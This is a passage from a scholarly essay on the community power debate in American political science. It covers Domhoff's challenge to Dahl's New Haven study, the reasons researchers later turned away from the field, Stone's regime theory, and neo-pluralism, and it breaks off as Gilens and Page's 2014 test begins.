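Many of the small bankers and property owners were also Jewish or Italian, and the clubs admitted no Jews and very few Italian-Americans. Domhoff says that Dahl, in a 1979 review of the book, accused him of excluding these people, when the clubs had excluded them. On the facts Domhoff gives, he is right that the clubs did it. But their exclusion also supports part of Dahl's argument, that inequalities were dispersed, because a rich man whom the Lawn Club would not admit had wealth without social standing.

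None of this evidence shows who ran the city. By Dahl's test, Domhoff had made a good case that a well-defined group existed, but he still had to identify decisions in which the group prevailed over others.

### Redevelopment in the records

Domhoff dismissed two of Dahl's three subjects, party nominations and the schools. He saw no evidence that business cared which candidate a party nominated. He argued that the school decisions Dahl studied, such as an eye-testing programme and rules for promoting teachers, were of little interest to rich families who used private or suburban schools. These families cared about the cost of the schools, and he pointed to the Board of Finance, whose members came overwhelmingly from business. The aldermen could raise the tax rate it recommended but not lower it, and could cut its budget estimates but not increase them. Domhoff called this a "hammerlock" on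 the schools. But the mayor appointed the board, so a pluralist could describe the same arrangement as a mayor choosing whom to put in charge of the budget. It would help to know whether any mayor could have appointed people from outside business.

Domhoff found new evidence about redevelopment in the records of the Chamber of Commerce. Dahl had written that Mayor Lee had to coax and bargain with business leaders to win their support for the programme after he took office in 1954. The records show that the Chamber's leaders had been working on such plans since the early 1940s. A week after Lee was elected in November 1953, the Chamber decided to ask him for a meeting, where its officers would explain the whole programme and urge him to get started. They met on 19 November, and the minutes report that Lee was "in entire agreement with a program for action".

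These minutes are the strongest evidence in the restudy. Nobody wrote them to influence a later argument, whereas Dahl had relied on interviews from several years after the events, largely with Lee and his chief assistant, Edward Logue, who had reasons to stress their own part. The new evidence should have ended the dispute over whether business was interested in redevelopment before Lee arrived. But Domhoff himself says the minutes do not prove that the Chamber caused the programme.

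Dahl knew that older plans existed. He thought they had come to nothing because they were expensive, because there was no political process for agreeing on them, and because officials saw more to lose than to gain. Domhoff gave other reasons for the delay. The city had to wait for a decision on the route of a new highway and for a court ruling that redevelopment was constitutional, and no federally funded project anywhere moved past planning until Congress changed the law in 1954. Lee took office that year, so the timing in New Haven fits both explanations.

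The size of the programme separates the two explanations a little better. Wolfinger cited a calculation that by 1966 New Haven's figure was $790 per resident, against an average of $54 for all cities. He and Dahl thought Mayor Lee's skill explained the city's success. Domhoff pointed instead to Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee who became a senator for Connecticut in 1952 and sat on the committee that oversaw the federal programme. Domhoff calculated that in 1972 Connecticut led all the states in grants per head, and that even without New Haven it came second only to Alaska. Lee's skill can hardly explain that second result. But Bush left the Senate in January 1963, so part of the money in those figures came after he had left the committee. Nor does the result for the whole state explain why New Haven received more than its neighbours.

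The records also show a problem with Dahl's test, whose second condition requires cases in which the elite wants one thing and others want another. At the Lawn Club in 1953, the businessmen and the mayor-elect wanted the same thing, so the test excludes the case. Domhoff saw such agreement as what business power normally looks like.

### The same interviews, read twice

In *Who Governs?*, Dahl had rejected the idea that the Economic Notables ruled New Haven covertly, partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens in his study had hinted at a "cabal". He added that scholars and reporters had found such groups in other cities without much trouble, so one that left no trace in New Haven was unlikely. He acknowledged that some residents firmly believed in a covert elite and had plausible evidence for it.

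One of the transcripts seems to contradict him. Harold Grabino, a lawyer at the city's Redevelopment Agency, told one of Dahl's assistants that the First New Haven National Bank was "at the top of the power structure". The city generally planned to lease out land in a downtown project, but the bank wanted to own its site and was going to get it. When asked why the bank was powerful, Grabino first suggested its control of investment money, then withdrew that and told the assistant to look at who was on its board. He said nothing happened in the city without the bank's support. The assistant noted that this "sounds like a quote from Hunter".

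Strictly speaking, Grabino's account of the bank is compatible with Dahl's claim that New Haven had no cabal. Dahl was writing about prominent citizens, and Grabino, a lawyer on the agency's staff, may not have been one of the fifty. Dahl was also writing about a secret group, while Grabino described a large bank with a public list of directors and did not suggest that it acted in secret or gave the mayor orders.

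Grabino does contradict another of Dahl's claims, that the Economic Notables were "simply one of the many groups" from which influential people occasionally emerged. Dahl wrote that almost anything said about their influence could be said with equal justice about half a dozen other groups. If Grabino was right, this is false, because it is hard to think of six groups in New Haven whose support was necessary for everything. Dahl refuted the claim that there was a cabal, which was easier to refute, but this did not establish that business was merely one group among many.

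But Grabino's remark is one informed man's opinion about who had power, the kind of evidence pluralists had rejected when Hunter used it. Domhoff gave it weight partly because the bank was also at the centre of his network of company boards, with 52 connections to 28 organisations. In a supplement to his main account, he writes that Grabino's idea deserves further investigation but that the network does not prove it right.

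Other interviews concern the bank's role in rebuilding Church Street, the main downtown street. When the first scheme collapsed, Lee's staff took a modest replacement to the bank. Domhoff quotes Grabino and Logue, who both said that the bank would support the project only if the city did it on a grander scale. In Dahl's book, by contrast, Logue sits down late one night and draws the boundaries of a bold project on a map, and Lee's circle keeps it secret for months. Domhoff calls this probably the least accurate interpretation in the book.

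The bank may have demanded a large project and left Logue to decide its boundaries. Dahl asked who had initiated the proposal, and his answer was Logue. Domhoff asked who had set the limits within which Logue worked. Domhoff's criticism is fair to the extent that the bank's demand was in Dahl's own transcripts and would have mattered to a reader judging the influence of business. But Logue also told the bankers that Lee could not carry the project alone and needed strong business support. That sounds like a bargain, since the bank in turn needed the city's power to take land and its access to federal money.

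A Chamber leader told Dahl that his organisation had its own ten-point programme, and that "Mayor Lee took the ball and has been throwing it ever since". Domhoff took this to mean that the Chamber had given the mayor its policy. Someone could also quote the remark as evidence that the mayor was in charge, since the leader said Lee had been the one acting on the programme.

The supposed elite came closest to an open defeat when Yale lost the chance to build housing on Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood beside the university. The city could not apply for federal money to clear the area without a private buyer for the land, and Yale's president told Dahl that the project would have died if Yale had not stepped forward. Domhoff regards this as conclusive evidence of elite power. But a local developer and his partners complained to federal officials that the bidding was rigged, and won the site.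 Domhoff treats this as a quarrel inside the power structure, because the developer was a member of the "growth coalition", his term for the local interests that profit from rising land values. If Yale's victories and defeats both count as victories for the coalition, it is unclear what would count as a defeat. The clearest example would be a project that went ahead against the wishes of Yale, the bank and the developers together, and Domhoff describes none.

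### The replies

Polsby answered Domhoff in the second edition of *Community Power and Political Theory* (1980). According to Domhoff, Dahl had relied on a draft of this reply for his own review the year before. Domhoff had also criticised the draft, and Polsby changed it before publication without telling Dahl. Domhoff also says that he had sent Dahl the manuscript of his book for comments and received no answer. He describes the charge about Jews and Italians in detail but says little about the rest of what Polsby and Dahl wrote, so it is hard to judge from his account how strong their case was.

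Douglas Rae, a Yale political scientist who had also been New Haven's chief administrative officer, returned to the subject in *City: Urbanism and Its End* (2003). By then hardly anyone defended what redevelopment had done. It had pushed poor families, many of them Black, out of their neighbourhoods, and the rebuilt downtown had not brought shoppers back. Domhoff reports that Rae deplored these results but insisted that Dahl, not Domhoff, was right about how the programme came about.

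Rae's position is consistent, because who suffers from a policy does not show who chose it. Yale, the hospital and the telephone company wanted land, and a mayor seeking votes and federal money might have offered it to them without any pressure. Domhoff concluded that the bank and Yale "ruled" in New Haven while Lee and Logue "governed". Someone who agrees with Rae can accept Domhoff's findings on the Lawn Club lunch, the bank's demands and the land, and still reject the word "ruled". Lee never openly refused the bank anything it badly wanted, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had.

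## When did political scientists turn away from community power, and why?

By the time Domhoff and Polsby were arguing in print over New Haven's redevelopment, other scholars considered the field finished. John Walton, who had compared the early studies in 1966, remarked ten years later that community power as a special field "is passe". Ricci (1980), in *Receiving Ideas in Political Analysis*, judged that such work "became less fashionable and influential as the 1970s wore on". These remarks suggest that the field came to an end in the early or middle 1970s.

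Publication counts suggest a later date. Yali Peng's *Intellectual Fads in Political Science* (1994), which quotes both remarks, counted 195 journal articles and 66 books on community power. Output grew gradually through the 1960s, boomed in the mid-1970s and fell sharply in the 1980s. It had not recovered by 1991, when the count stops. By this count, Walton declared the field passé when its output was near its peak.

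### How Peng counted

For articles, Peng used the Social Sciences Index, which lists journal articles by subject, and searched under two headings, "community power" (dating from 1968) and "community leadership" (dating from 1962). For books, Peng searched the University of Oregon library's computer catalogue back to 1953. The catalogue listed Hunter's *Community Power Structure* under "community leadership", which convinced Peng to include that heading in the count.

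Many of the articles came from people who wrote on the subject only once, so Peng repeated the count with just those authors who had published at least twice. Their output held up from 1974 to 1980, then dropped and never revived. The collapse was therefore not due only to occasional contributors leaving the subject.

Peng's count covers only part of the field. Curtis and Petras had found more than six hundred publications by 1970, while Peng counted 261 articles and books up to 1991. The gap is probably widest in the early years. "Two Faces of Power" came out in 1962, six years before the index had a heading for community power, so Peng could have counted it only if an indexer had filed it under community leadership. If many early articles are missing this way, the field was busier in the 1960s than Peng's curve shows.

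Part of the boom in the mid-1970s may be growth in the index itself. According to Herold and Messick's *The Social Sciences Index* (1981), a single index covered the social sciences and the humanities until April 1974, when the publisher split it in two and widened the coverage of both parts. The list of journals in EBSCO's *Social Sciences Index Retrospective* gives 1974 as the starting year for the *American Journal of Political Science*, the *British Journal of Political Science*, *Social Science Quarterly* and the *Journal of the American Institute of Planners*. Peng would have missed an article on community power in any of these in 1973 and counted it in 1975.

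The index also dropped some journals a few years later. EBSCO gives 1980 as the last year for *Community Development Journal* and *Education and Urban Society*, which might have carried work on local power. But the *American Political Science Review*, the *Journal of Politics* and the two main American sociology journals were still indexed in 1982. The loss of a few smaller journals seems unlikely to have caused a collapse that lasted a decade.

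The book count depends on what one university library bought, and a shrinking budget would lower the count for almost any subject. Still, the number of books on community power rose and fell at roughly the same time as the number of articles.

Peng acknowledged that publication lags behind research, but argued that this would not matter in data covering so many years. The lag would leave the shape of the curve intact but shift its dates. If a study took three years from the first interview to print, the articles of 1975 came from projects started around 1972. Walton could then be right that researchers were losing interest by 1976, although their earlier work was still coming out. But the regular authors kept up their output until 1980, so even with a three-year lag they would have been starting projects until about 1977.

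The index also combines all the social sciences. Sociologists, planners and anthropologists wrote on community power too, and Walton was a sociologist writing in a sociological journal, *Social Problems*. Political scientists may have left earlier than the others without Peng's curve showing it. The evidence fits a gradual loss of interest among political scientists during the 1970s, followed by a collapse in publication across all the disciplines after about 1980. The collapse is much better established than the exact date of the peak.

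### A deadlock over method

Political scientists may have given up on an argument that neither side could win. If so, the later publications should be mostly about method, and output should have fallen soon after the two sides reached deadlock.

There is good evidence that the later work was largely about method. In the second edition of *Community Power and Political Theory* (1980), Polsby observed that the study of community power had become less about politics in the real world than about "the writings of scholars" (quoted in Peng) and whether to believe what they reported. Polsby had contributed to this himself, since the first edition was mostly a critique of other people's studies. Curtis and Petras had noticed the same thing ten years earlier, when studies of whole communities were already a small minority of the publications they counted. In 1975 sociologists were still debating,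 in articles such as *Community Power Structures and Methods' Artifacts*, whether methods produced the findings.

Arguing about method also left less time for a question that mattered more to the towns' residents: what difference did it make whether a few people or many held power? *Community Power and Community Mobilization*, an article in the *Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*, pointed out that scholars had seldom asked this. Concentrated power might make it easier to organise a town behind a new hospital, for example, or easier to block one. Researchers could have looked for an answer without first settling every dispute over method, and finding one would have given mayors and voters a reason to care which side was right.

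The timing fits the deadlock explanation less well. By 1971 Wolfinger had declared research on nondecisions impracticable, and the critics had decided that studying open decisions missed the point. Yet output grew for several more years. A deadlock can keep a field busy, because people publish replies to each criticism. It probably does more harm later, when graduate students choosing a topic cannot think of a finding that would change anybody's mind. This could explain a decline some years after the deadlock, but not how many years after, so it would fit almost any date.

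### Two winners

Keith Dowding and his colleagues, who studied power in British cities, gave a different account of how the debate ended. According to *Rational Choice and Community Power Structures* (1995), it "concluded with each side believing they had won", after which political theorists defined power so generally that it became very difficult to investigate, and urban scholars moved on to more manageable problems.

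This fits much of what the participants wrote. Merelman reported in 1968 that many observers thought the pluralists had won. Ten years later Domhoff thought he had refuted Dahl on New Haven, but Polsby replied as though he had not. Lukes's third dimension of power is a good example of a theory that is hard to apply in fieldwork.

It also explains why no one ever conceded. Scholars often look for new evidence when they believe they have lost, but neither side has much reason to fund another restudy of New Haven when both believe they have won. Still, the pluralists had felt confident since the early 1960s, long before output fell, so their confidence alone did not stop the research. Dowding and his colleagues had some incentive to describe the earlier debate as a failure, since they were introducing their own approach, which they said exposed the errors of all sides, but the description seems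 fair.

### War, riots and the revolt against behavioralism

Some explanations involve events outside the universities. By the mid-1960s the United States was at war in Vietnam and there were riots in its cities, and many younger members of the discipline thought political scientists had little to say about either. They blamed much of this on behavioralism, and community power was one of its best-known subjects.

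Publications on community power rose from the late 1960s, around the time dissenters founded the Caucus for a New Political Science. If the war and the riots had driven political scientists away from the subject, publications should have fallen. The index may exaggerate the rise, but it shows no sign of an early fall. The rise makes sense, because riots lead people to ask who has been running their city.

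The revolt did change who was writing and what they wanted to know. In 1969 David Easton, as president of the American Political Science Association, announced a "post-behavioral revolution" whose supporters wanted research to bear on the crises of the day. Three years later the association published a parody of the results, *The Post-Behavioral Revolution in Community Power*, under the name of Arthur Clun. It joked that on some campuses it took "quite a lot of courage, not to say eccentricity" to express a pluralist thought (Clun 1972). A parody is weak evidence of what most people believed, and this one was plainly the work of a pluralist sympathiser. But the opponents of behavioralism it mocked, including Parenti and Domhoff, were publishing new work on community power in the early 1970s.

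They may have damaged it later, because some of them no longer cared about the question that had held it together. Clun quotes Parenti, who wrote that Newark's Black residents lived in the world of the ruled. Parenti argued that this was true whether the rulers were a single elite or several competing groups, because the landlords, the mayor, the courts and the police all opposed the residents' modest demands. Someone who agreed with him could still study power, but would have had little reason to spend three years working out whether the elitists or the pluralists were right about Newark.

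Events also made pluralism harder to believe. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Stone and Robert Whelan write that a deep racial divide had become evident by the 1970s, contradicting the consensus Dahl had assumed, and that the pluralists' view of cities was sharply at odds with what was happening. Their account explains why pluralism lost ground, but not why the study of community power as a whole did. Pluralism's failure should have helped Hunter's successors and led students to look for the elites that the pluralists had missed. Some did, and work of this kind increased for a while, but it did not last.

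### When the city stopped standing for the nation

In 1975 New York City could no longer pay its debts, and a Financial Control Board took charge of its finances. Stone and Whelan treat this as the event that put economic questions at the centre of urban research and made it hard to believe that business leaders had only a remote role in city politics. The timing fits, because the crisis came near the peak of publishing on community power, and a scholar who changed direction in 1976 would have stopped publishing on the subject around 1980.

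The crisis was awkward for both sides in the older debate because neither side's method would have revealed much about the lenders and officials outside City Hall who could now overrule New York's elected leaders. Studying decisions could show who had won each fight over the city's budget in the 1960s, and studying reputations could show who was thought to run the city. Researchers shifted from studying who made the city's decisions to studying how much the city could decide at all.

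Washington was already paying for much of New Haven's redevelopment when Dahl studied it, and a national company already owned one of the city's largest factories. If federal money and national firms made a city a poor model of the nation, they also did so in 1957, when the field was growing. Their growth therefore cannot explain why the field declined when it did, unless scholars were slow to see what it meant and the fiscal crisis, perhaps, made them see it.

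If this explanation is right, people who had studied a city because they were interested in the nation should have turned to studying the nation directly, while people interested in cities for their own sake should have stayed. The second group does seem to have stayed. Urban politics survived as a speciality, and its members found new questions about local economies and government. There is no count of where the first group went.

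### A small corner of the discipline

Power is a central concept in political science, and Peng reports Ricci as saying that scholars throughout the discipline followed community power research with great interest and regarded it as, in a sense, political science itself. But the research was about cities, and few political scientists specialise in cities.

Hochschild (2008), in *Clarence N. Stone and the Study of Urban Politics*, shows how few political scientists study urban politics. In 2006 the American Political Science Association's urban politics section had 346 members, making it one of the smallest of the association's 34 sections. The comparative politics section, whose members study other countries' governments, had 1,594. The two had been almost exactly the same size in 1989. Hochschild also cites a finding that only a tiny fraction of the articles in the *American Political Science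 Review* had ever dealt with urban politics, even in the 1960s and 1970s.

A speciality with a few hundred members may die out when outsiders lose interest, whereas one with thousands carries on and trains successors. The small size of urban politics therefore helps to explain why research on community power declined so far and did not recover. It cannot explain why the decline began, because urban politics was also small during the boom.

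The membership figures also show that the study of cities did not vanish along with community power. The urban section peaked at 467 members in 1992, about ten years after the collapse that Peng found. In sociology, the section on community and urban research grew from around 550 members to 725 by 2006, although the sociologists' association was slightly smaller than the political scientists'. Geographers were also very interested in cities. Hochschild concluded that scholars were still drawn to cities but not to the study of power or politics in them.

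She supported this with a search of ten leading political science journals from 1995 to 2007. The terms "political power" and "city" occurred together 184 times, against 455 times for "economy" and "city" and 405 for "culture" and "city". Hochschild thought the ratios "at least suggestive", which is about right, because an article can be about power without using the phrase "political power". She suggested that political scientists who wrote about cities had come to explain events by impersonal structures and institutions, where earlier writers had explained them by what people did.

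### The comparison with political socialization

These explanations are specific to community power. To check whether something more general was at work, Peng compared it with political socialization, the study of how people, especially children, acquire their political attitudes. Herbert Hyman's 1959 book *Political Socialization* launched that field. By 1968 the American Political Science Association's directory listed it as a subdivision, and in 1975 one observer wrote that few fields had expanded as much in recent years.

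Peng counted its publications in the same index and the same library, with the following results:

| | Community power | Political socialization |
|---|---|---|
| Founding book | Hunter, 1953 | Hyman, 1959 |
| Articles | 195 (1962–1991) | 389 (1967–1991) |
| Books | 66 (1953–1991) | 85 (1959–1991) |
| Articles per book | 2.95 | 4.58 |
| Peak in articles | Mid-1970s | 1974 |
| Recovery after the fall | None | Small rises in 1989 and 1991 |

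The numbers of articles on community power and on socialization rose and fell almost together, apart from late rises that disappear when Peng leaves out authors who published only once. But socialization researchers were not divided into elitists and pluralists, did not argue over reputations and decisions, and did not have to show that New Haven resembled the United States. Such troubles were therefore not necessary for a decline like this, which makes a cause common to the discipline more likely.

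This is the best evidence against explaining the decline by the debate alone, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. Peng chose the two fields partly because both were known to have grown in the 1960s, peaked in the 1970s and declined in the 1980s, so the count was unlikely to show two very different curves. It confirmed the known pattern and added detail. Peng did not count a field that lasted, such as comparative politics, or measure the growth of political science as a whole, so we cannot tell how unusual the two declines were.

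Changes in the index also affect both curves. It added *Child Development*, *Developmental Psychology* and *Adolescence* in 1974, the year articles on political socialization peaked, and dropped *Adolescence* and *Sociology of Education* in 1980. Two fields that gained and lost journals in the same years would look somewhat alike even if their histories were unrelated. These changes affect the exact shape of the curves more than the long decline that followed.

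Political socialization research also reached a deadlock. Critics in the 1970s complained that the field claimed to study learning but used no theory of learning. They found little evidence that political attitudes passed steadily from one generation to the next, or that children's political views predicted their behavior as adults. Critics of community power research said that researchers found an elite, or found none, because of the methods they used. People in both fields had expected a general result, and by the mid-1970s neither field had one that most of its members accepted. Both fields may have been disappointing, but for different reasons.

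A political objection that both fields faced at about the same time also complicates the comparison, because a general reaction against conservative-looking research could have caused both to decline. Many students of socialization asked how a political system maintains itself, and answered that each generation teaches the next to support it. In their view, a child who learns to trust the president helps keep the system stable. In 1975 a critic charged that this approach had a conservative bias in favour of the status quo. Walker had made much the same charge against the pluralists.

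The history of voting research suggests that an accusation of conservative bias was not enough to end a field. Walker's targets had included Bernard Berelson and his colleagues, whose book was about how people vote, and the charge of complacency applied to their work at least as well as to Dahl's. Yet the study of voting later became one of the largest parts of political science. One difference may be that national surveys give voting researchers new, comparable data at every election, while a researcher studying community power had to move to a town and start again.

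### Science and the defence of democracy

Ricci offered an explanation that would cover both fields. In *The Tragedy of Political Science* (1984), he argued that political scientists hold three beliefs that are hard to reconcile: that politics is important, that they should study it scientifically, and that their work should help preserve democracy. In his account, they choose an important subject and look for a scientific way to study it. The results do little for democracy, or even cast doubt on it, so they choose another subject in the hope of doing better.

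Community power fits this account well. Power is one of the most important subjects in political science, and Dahl studied it in a way that others could check. The pluralists could present his findings as good news for democracy, though Walker and Bachrach did not accept this. Hunter's findings were plainly bad news. A political scientist who wanted research to strengthen democracy could be unhappy with either result and move on.

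The history of research on political socialization can be told the same way. If schools and families taught children to support democratic government, a scientific account of how they did it would be useful to a democracy. The research seemed less useful once it found little connection between childhood attitudes and adult behaviour, and the early findings had already begun to look like a defence of the existing order.

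The account is too general, because it fits almost any subject. Research on voting produced equally unwelcome results, including strong evidence that many voters know little about politics, yet it flourished. Ricci's circle also cannot explain why political scientists left community power in the late 1970s and not in 1966, when Walker's article appeared. It usefully describes the pressures on people choosing what to study, but something else must determine which subjects survive.

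Ricci's explanation makes one testable prediction. He wrote about political scientists, and sociologists do not have the same professional duty to democracy. If he is right, political scientists should have left the field sooner and in larger numbers than sociologists. Peng's count does not separate the disciplines, but a researcher could look up each author's department for the 195 articles.

### Careers

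Peng drew on Ricci's three commitments and on the fragmentation of political science, whose members don't agree on methods or priorities and so are always starting something new. Because both are permanent features of the discipline, they may make fads likely but cannot explain when a particular one ends. To explain the timing, Peng turned to the rewards of an academic career.

The argument starts from research on economists, which found that professors who publish more earn more, and that those whose work is cited earn more still. In an established field, well-known scholars have the grants, good posts and invitations from editors, so newcomers have trouble competing. In a new field nobody has these advantages yet, and even editors are not sure what counts as good work. A famous book makes the subject respectable, as Hunter's and Dahl's did. It is then relatively easy to publish articles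 and find money, so more people join.

As more scholars join a debate, competition rises and each new article benefits its author less. Eventually writing another is no longer worth the effort and they leave, just as a firm closes when staying open costs more than shutting down.

Peng expected young scholars to respond most strongly. Suppose an article adds $500 a year to the salary of a professor five years from retirement, but only $200 a year to that of an assistant professor with thirty years left. Over the rest of their careers, the article is worth $2,500 to the professor and $6,000 to the assistant professor. Peng did not claim that young scholars make this calculation. They mostly want recognition and the feeling of being at the cutting edge, and the financial gain follows.

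The model has the merit of applying to both fields without relying on a dispute over method, a riot or a fiscal crisis. It also fits the large number of people who contributed only one article. But Peng gave no figures on authors' ages, salaries or rejection rates, so the model remains a plausible but unproven explanation of the two curves.

The model does not fully fit the curves. In Peng's account, a few scholars build up an advantage during the boom and "hang on long after the fad is gone", or take their reputations to another field. If most had hung on, the output of regular authors should have fallen more slowly than that of occasional ones. According to Peng, it followed the same pattern, so most of the established authors must have gone elsewhere, and the model does not predict when they would stay or leave. The boom also came about twenty years after Hunter's book, which is slow for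 a subject in which publishing was supposed to be easy.

Peng also made a second argument about journals, based on a study of several disciplines which found that journals reject more articles where scholars agree less about their subject. Peng assumed that the same holds within a discipline, so that a field with little agreement has more articles rejected and declines. But scholars agree least in new fields, which the career model describes as the easiest to publish in. Both could be true at different stages, if editors accept articles more readily while a subject is exciting and become stricter once they have read many articles on it. Testing this would require the journals' records.

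Peng listed other causes, including the supply of foundation money and the state of the economy, but did not test them. The best-known source of such money, the Ford Foundation's Behavioral Sciences Program, closed in 1957, before Dahl or Hyman published the books that made their subjects popular. Its closing can hardly have caused a decline some twenty years later, although other funders may have changed their priorities in the meantime.

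The career model also explains why a field might empty quickly once it starts to decline. A young political scientist in 1978 could choose another subject without having an opinion on nondecisions, simply because her teachers had stopped assigning the latest work on community power and the new jobs were in other subjects. The deadlock over method and the fiscal crisis in New York gave people reasons to look elsewhere, and once enough of them had done so, their students had a career reason to follow, whatever they thought of the research on Atlanta and New Haven.

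Peng took his description of how fads end from L. S. Penrose, who had studied a craze among doctors for treating skin diseases with thallium. In the last phase of a fad, a few enthusiasts keep the idea alive, and it may spread again if circumstances favour it. Among the enthusiasts for community power, Hunter published his second study of Atlanta in 1980, when he was nearly seventy, and Domhoff was still adding material on New Haven to his website decades after most political scientists had stopped arguing about it.

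## Did the question of who governs come back?

By the mid-1980s scholars rarely used the label "community power", but they were still asking who governs. Those who studied cities wrote about "urban regimes", and those who studied national politics wrote about "responsiveness", meaning how closely government action follows what different groups of people want. Leading pluralists had also begun to revise their view of business.

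### Stone's return to Atlanta

In 1976, the year Walton called community power passé, Clarence Stone published *Economic Growth and Neighborhood Discontent*, a study of urban renewal in Atlanta. Hunter had asked Atlantans who was powerful, but Stone studied decisions, as the pluralists did. He followed renewal decisions through the 1950s and 1960s and compared how city hall treated proposals from business and from neighbourhood groups. Business did much better. Neighbourhood groups sometimes won, especially after protests, but struggled to keep their gains. These findings largely supported Hunter's claim about the influence of business.

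In a 1988 article on Hunter, Stone argued that Atlanta's businessmen had "preemptive power", meaning that their position made them the obvious allies for anyone who wanted to govern. He did not find a committee of bankers giving orders. A mayor could defy the businessmen, but would then have to find money, expertise and organisation elsewhere.

Pluralists could reply that southern cities were special because business met less opposition there. Atlanta had one dominant party and weak unions, and for much of its history it kept most Black residents from voting in the elections that mattered.

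Stone's second book, *Regime Politics* (1989), weakens this reply because it follows Atlanta from 1946, when a court ruling opened Georgia's Democratic primary to Black voters, to 1988. By then the city had a Black majority and had elected Black mayors for fifteen years. The first, Maynard Jackson, won in 1973 with the support of Black voters and neighbourhood activists and owed the downtown businessmen little. He kept them at a distance at first, but in Stone's account he moved closer to them in office, and his successor, Andrew Young, worked with them openly. Black voters won a share of power, including city contracts and jobs, without displacing business from the governing coalition.

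Northern cities had similar alliances. Stone and Whelan list Chicago, Boston, Pittsburgh, St. Louis and New Haven among the places where party politicians and business executives put aside old quarrels after the Second World War to rebuild the city centre. They quote Mayor Lee's description of the coalition behind New Haven's programme, which Dahl had printed in *Who Governs?*: "We've got the biggest muscles, the biggest set of muscles in New Haven." Lee said its members controlled wealth and industries, represented banks, and headed unions. The remark shows that Lee thought he needed the bankers, which is close to what Stone found in Atlanta, but it does not show that they led him.

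### From who rules to who can get things done

Stone called such an alliance an "urban regime", an informal arrangement for governing a city. The idea rests on the fact that in American cities voters choose who holds office, while private owners decide where to invest. A mayor who wants to rebuild downtown has legal authority but needs credit, land, technical advice and favourable newspaper coverage. According to Stone, anyone seeking these things in Atlanta would probably come into contact with the downtown business elite's civic network.

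Stone therefore distinguished "power over", the ability to control other people, from "power to", the ability to get something done. Hochschild reports that Stone had conducted "a career-long dialogue" with Dahl's book, and illustrates "power to" with a mayor who wants better schools but can do very little, even though nobody dominates him. Voters elect the school board separately, and it has its own budget. The superintendent answers to the board, the teachers' union protects its members, a court supervises some of the spending, and middle-class families are leaving for the suburbs.

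This approach fits some evidence better than either side of the old debate did. The sociologist Robert Crain found that school desegregation went peacefully in cities where the civic elite took part in school politics, such as Atlanta and Baltimore, and easily turned violent where the elite stayed out, as in Boston and New Orleans. A pluralist might have counted the elite's absence in Boston as a sign of dispersed power, and an elitist might have objected to its presence in Atlanta, but neither view would have helped a parent judge which city was safer.

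But a researcher who asks how a coalition gets things done can overlook the people outside it. Stone's later work did consider them, and dealt with how poor neighbourhoods might gain a place in governing coalitions. Others thought he made too much of politics. Paul Peterson argued in *City Limits* (1981) that competition between cities for investment largely determined their policies, whoever was in office. If Peterson was right, neither the elitists nor the pluralists had been studying the main cause of city policy.

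### Dahl and Lindblom change their minds about business

In 1976 Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom reissued their 1953 book, *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*, with a long new introduction. They wrote that businessmen play a role in politics "qualitatively different from that of any interest group", and that social scientists, themselves included, had been wrong to treat business as one group among many. They thought Americans could not come much closer to political equality without "major structural reforms" and a redistribution of wealth and income, and they called for both.

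Lindblom explained the reasoning in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, businesses make many of the decisions that everyone depends on, such as how many people to hire and where to build. A government can induce them to invest but cannot order them to, and if it fails, people lose their jobs and blame the officials. Officials therefore have reason to look after business even when no one lobbies them. Lindblom called this advantage the "privileged position" of business. He also thought that business normally kept "grand issues", such as private enterprise itself and the distribution of wealth, off the political agenda. Bachrach and Baratz, and Ono after them, had made similar arguments in the 1960s.

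Dahl went further in some respects, arguing in *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982) that a large corporation is in effect a political system because it has great power over people who cannot vote on its leaders. He added that if property rights rest on a person's claim to the products of his own labour, employees have a better claim to own the firm than its stockholders do. He also held that a socialist economy could be pluralist if it was decentralised, though he acknowledged that every existing polyarchy had mostly private ownership.

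Neither man withdrew the findings on New Haven. One can accept that Mayor Lee, not the Economic Notables, took the initiative on redevelopment and still think he worked within limits that every mayor in a market economy faces. But the revision undercuts Dahl's earlier view of the Notables as one influential group among many.

### Manley's "Pluralism I" and "Pluralism II"

John Manley, a Stanford political scientist writing from a Marxist standpoint, thought the revision had broken the theory. In *Neo-Pluralism*, Manley (1983) called the older theory "Pluralism I". It held that many elites compete, each has influence in its own area, and no single resource, such as money, gives anyone excessive power. The revised version, "Pluralism II", kept most of this but added that business was privileged, inequality was unjust and the system needed structural reform.

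Manley's best argument was that pluralism needs a rough balance among groups, since otherwise nothing distinguishes it from a theory of elite or class rule. He accepted Dahl's point that it was absurd to suppose pluralists thought all groups equally able to defend their interests. But Dahl and Lindblom had never said how unequal groups could be before a country stopped being a pluralist democracy. In 1958 Dahl had made much the same complaint about the elite theorists.

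Manley also doubted that their remedies matched their diagnosis. They wanted structural reform but expected it to come through small steps, which they described as "smuggling" reform into society. They blamed the American public for an irrational attachment to private ownership. Manley replied that "where there are addicts, there are pushers," and pointed out that neither major party had ever offered the public a choice between capitalism and socialism.

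His alternative was harder to test than the theory he attacked. He argued that inequality is essential to capitalism, but his theory does not explain why capitalist countries differ considerably in how unequal they are. He also allowed that a capitalist state might regulate or even expropriate individual capitalists to protect the system as a whole. The theory was therefore compatible with both victories and defeats for business, a problem the neo-elitists had also faced.

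Dahl and Lindblom replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. Most of the works cited in Dahl's *Comment on Manley* (1983) concern Marxism, socialism or worker-run firms, and none is a study of an American city. Manley answered them both in *Pluralism and Class* (1984). By then the argument over pluralism had moved to the merits of capitalism, and further fieldwork on power in cities could have contributed little to it.

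### Testing the theories on 1,779 questions

Thirty years later, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to test the rival theories against each other for the whole country in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They started from four simplified theories. In the first, policy follows the wishes of the average citizen. In the second, it follows the wishes of people with high incomes or great wealth. The other two are forms of pluralism, in which organised groups shape policy. Under "majoritarian pluralism", which they thought was close to Dahl's view, the groups together represent the public fairly well. Under "biased pluralism", business groups predominate.

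Gilens had collected questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. After he dropped unsuitable ones, such as those on constitutional amendments, 1,779 remained. For each question he estimated support at the median income and at the ninetieth percentile, where a household received about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. He and his assistants then checked whether the government had adopted the change within four years.

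They also recorded where powerful interest groups stood, using *Fortune* magazine's lists of influential lobbies and ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. The measure was

net alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

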